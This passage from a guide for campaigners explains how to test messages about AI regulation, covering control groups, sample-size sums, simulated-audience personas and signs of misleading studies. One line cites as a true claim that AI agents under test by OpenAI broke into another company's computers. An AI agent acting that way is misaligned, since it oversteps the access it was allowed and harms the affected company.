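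2. Write competing messages. The two drafts should differ only in the sentences about who decides, or she'll learn which one to use but not why. She should also remember that opponents will be speaking. When Brodeur and colleagues gave people one of two opposing messages about AI and the environment, the negative one raised support for regulation and the positive one raised support for subsidies. Their experiment doesn't show what happens when the same person hears both.

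3. Include a control group, which reads something of similar length on an unrelated subject. Without one, she could find the better of two drafts and never notice that both had reduced support for a pause.

4. Fix the outcomes in advance. She should write down the exact question that will decide the matter, and register the plan publicly if she can. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* shows why. In this preliminary British experiment, disruptive protest raised support for climate policies but made people identify less as environmentalists. Someone who chose the outcome afterwards could call that a success or a failure.

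5. Randomise. A computer should decide who reads what. If everyone reads several messages, the order should be random too. *Gambling products are designed to be addictive* reports that 4,094 British gamblers judged ten messages, and that they rated a message more favourably when it happened to come later. A campaigner who always put her favourite last would give it an unfair advantage.

6. Measure again later, perhaps after a month. If 30% of people don't reply the second time, she needs to start with about 43% more than the sums below suggest. She should also check whether more people dropped out of one group than another. A message that drives sceptics away will seem to have persuaded the people who are left.

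7. Check whether people understood the facts correctly. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, offers a useful model in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It asked 2,858 people how far they believed various political claims, some true and some false, and then had them research the subjects with a chatbot or a search engine. The campaigner could ask about a true claim (AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers) and a false one (most AI researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity). She needs the false claim because frightened readers may agree with anything frightening. If a draft wins support by making more people believe it, she shouldn't use that draft.

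### How many people it takes

Suppose 50% of the control group supports a pause and the campaigner hopes her message will raise this to 55%. She needs about 1,565 people in each group, or 4,695 in total if she tests two messages against a control group.

She needs so many people because two groups will differ a little by luck even if they read the same text. With 1,565 people in each group, luck alone produces a gap of more than 3.5 percentage points only about one time in twenty. Researchers therefore treat a bigger gap as probably real, which is what testing "at the 5% level" means. If the message really adds five points, she might observe a gap of four or seven, but it will be more than 3.5 about four times in five. The experiment therefore has 80% power, which means it would miss a real five-point effect about one time in five.

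The sum itself is short:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary, and 0.05 is the difference she wants to detect. A slightly more exact formula gives 1,565. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52.5% would take roughly 6,270 people per group, while detecting a rise to 60% would take fewer than 400.

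Small experiments can mislead even when they seem to succeed. About 225 people read each of the FrameWorks Institute's messages. With groups of that size, a gap on a yes-or-no question has to be more than about nine percentage points to be statistically significant. A real five-point effect would reach that threshold less than one time in five, and when it did, it would look nearly twice as large as it was.

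A related sum gives the margin of error of a poll. Trippenbach and colleagues had 1,063 respondents. If half of a random sample of that size says yes to something, the margin is about three points, meaning that about 95 out of 100 such polls would come within three points of the true figure. If someone split those respondents equally among five audience segments, each would have about 213 people:

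1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 213) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points

A result of 50% in one segment would then be compatible with anything from about 43% to 57%. When two segments are compared, both figures are uncertain, so they would have to differ by about 9.5 points before luck became an unlikely explanation. The margin also covers only luck, not errors from an unrepresentative sample.

### What each kind of test can show

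| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | How people reason, and which words they misunderstand | How common that reasoning is |
| Focus groups with dials | Which sentences listeners liked or disliked as they heard them | Whether anyone changed their mind |
| Forced ranking | Which of several messages people prefer | Whether any of the messages works |
| Survey experiment | What a message did, on average, to people's answers | Whether people will act on their answers |
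| Field trial | What people did after meeting the message in ordinary life | Usually, why they did it or what they understood |

Researchers often combine these methods. Between rounds of its surveys, the FrameWorks Institute used group discussions with 36 people to refine the messages that had done well and to see how people talked about them with each other. A group that size is suitable for this purpose but far too small to measure a five-point change. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, the British study that sorted adults into six groups, reported dial tests alongside A/B tests, in which people see different versions and researchers compare the results. Listeners may enjoy a sentence without changing their policy priorities, and only the A/B test would show this.

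A campaigner with a dozen drafts can't test each one on 1,565 people. *Helping users to assess content online*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes an alternative called an adaptive trial. A computer checks the results as they come in and adjusts how it assigns later participants, so researchers can compare more options and find the best ones more efficiently. Ofcom showed 6,000 people a simulated social media feed and used this method to test ways of helping them spot false posts.

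Field trials need much larger numbers because most people ignore most messages. If 0.5% of people click on one advertisement and 0.6% on another, it takes about 86,000 people per group to detect the difference reliably. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a trial that researchers ran with the protest group Extinction Rebellion UK. It compared an urgent instruction with a polite invitation in Facebook advertisements for local climate events, which reached over 350,000 people in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Clicks are weak evidence that people will attend an event, because clicking is much easier than turning up.

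### The trial that put extinction last

Social Change Lab followed much of this procedure in a British trial. It registered its plan in advance, assigned 3,467 adults at random and offered them a real petition to sign. Environmental harm moved people most and extinction least. Searches in October 2026 did not find the lab's own report, so these results come second-hand from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

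In a funding proposal on Manifund, the lab planned experiments in Britain and the United States, each with eight groups, covering harms such as lost jobs, warfare, surveillance and existential risk. It would measure both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. If the British trial kept to eight equal groups, each had about 433 people, enough to reliably detect a gap of roughly 9.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, but not a gap of five.

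The headline scores are hard to interpret. Extinction's score of 14, against 100 for environmental harm, doesn't mean that it moved a seventh as many people. The essay also doesn't give the uncertainty around each score, so the gap between jobs (58) and damage to relationships (38) could be due to chance.

Over a quarter of all the people in the trial signed the petition, a high share compared with about 3% in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. But without separate figures for each harm and for people who read about none, nobody can tell whether reading about a particular harm made people more likely to sign.

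According to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act when the harm was happening now and when they felt concern for others. This doesn't establish that making people angry would lead them to act, because only what they read was randomly assigned, and those already inclined to protest may have got angrier. The ranking might also have been different a month earlier, since anger about child safety surged in participants' written comments during the week of greatest outrage over fake nude images made with the chatbot Grok.

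The lab acknowledged in its proposal that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail outside it. Its recent funders also included the Climate Emergency Fund. That funding is a good reason to want to see the exact texts that put the environment first, though it isn't evidence that anyone influenced the result, and registering the plan makes such influence harder.

### Audiences simulated by software

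Testing on people is slow and costs money; the lab budgeted $13,175 just to recruit participants. A cheaper option is to have a language model play the audience. Safe to Say, a project that writes messaging advice for groups campaigning on AI governance, uses 17 simulated personas representing policymakers' staff, journalists and sections of the public. The simulation first predicts whether each kind of person would pay attention to a message, then analyses their reaction.

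Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how* gives the example of a message that AI companies have spent $175 million "buying elections" and that the law should forbid it. In the simulation, a policymaker's aide repeats this to a colleague, who tells a partner, who tells a friend. The friend hears only that some people want to ban technology companies from making political donations. In another case, Safe to Say found that its simulated audience agreed with a message about safety tests but saw nothing to do about it. A writer can easily miss either fault in her own work, and software can check hundreds of drafts for them in an afternoon.

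None of this shows that the personas react as people do. Safe to Say calls its method a screening tool and "not a prediction engine", and a person can overrule the results. It says its method is based on research with real people, but it publishes no comparison between its personas' reactions and those of real people. Some of that research also supports less than the site claims. The site warns that one word can lower support by 9 to 20 points, but the evidence comes from messages about climate change. It also says the 1,063 people surveyed by Trippenbach and colleagues ranked messages across five segments, but the segments came from a different survey.

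One way to validate the method would be to have the personas rank messages that researchers have already tested on people, without access to the results, and check whether the rankings match. The Social Change Lab trial wouldn't be a fair test for Safe to Say, because the project already uses the trial's findings.

Even personas that passed could not replace people. A model asked to play a conservative farmer may reproduce what other people write about conservative farmers. Asking it a thousand times shows how consistent its answers are, but doesn't produce a sample of a thousand farmers, so the calculations above don't apply. It may also have no information about last week's news. The campaigner is looking for a difference of about five points, and she can't trust a simulation to find it unless its errors are smaller than that.

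She can try the retelling test on people for free. One friend reads the message and explains it from memory to a second, who explains it to a third. She then writes down what the third friend heard. Three friends can't tell her how the public will react, but if the third didn't hear about the law she wants, the draft needs work.

### Signs of a misleading test

Campaigners, companies and consultants all publish tests of messages about AI. Some faults are easy to spot from outside:

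- There is no control group. "After watching our film, 60% supported a pause" means little until the reader knows how many would have supported one anyway.
- People may have answered to please the researcher. The pilot by Wilson, in which people judged a text's effect on themselves, had this weakness. It is safer to ask every group the same plain question about regulation, without mentioning the text, and compare the answers.
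- The researchers measured only immediate effects. A text can put a subject at the front of someone's mind for an hour without changing what they think. In the British experiment on climate protests, the importance people gave the issue was easier to shift than their other attitudes, and fluctuated more.
- They measured many outcomes and reported one. With 20 unrelated questions, even a worthless message has a 64% chance of producing at least one result that looks significant at the 5% level. Comparing the report with the registered plan usually exposes this.
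- The sponsor publishes only its successes. Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026), in *Persuasion with Precision*, used a randomised trial and a survey of 2,004 British adults to find out which arguments about AI change attitudes. They work for Teneo, a consultancy that has an interest in showing that well-chosen arguments work. Their trial may be perfectly sound. With any sponsor like this, a reader should look for a full list of the arguments tested, including the ones that did nothing.
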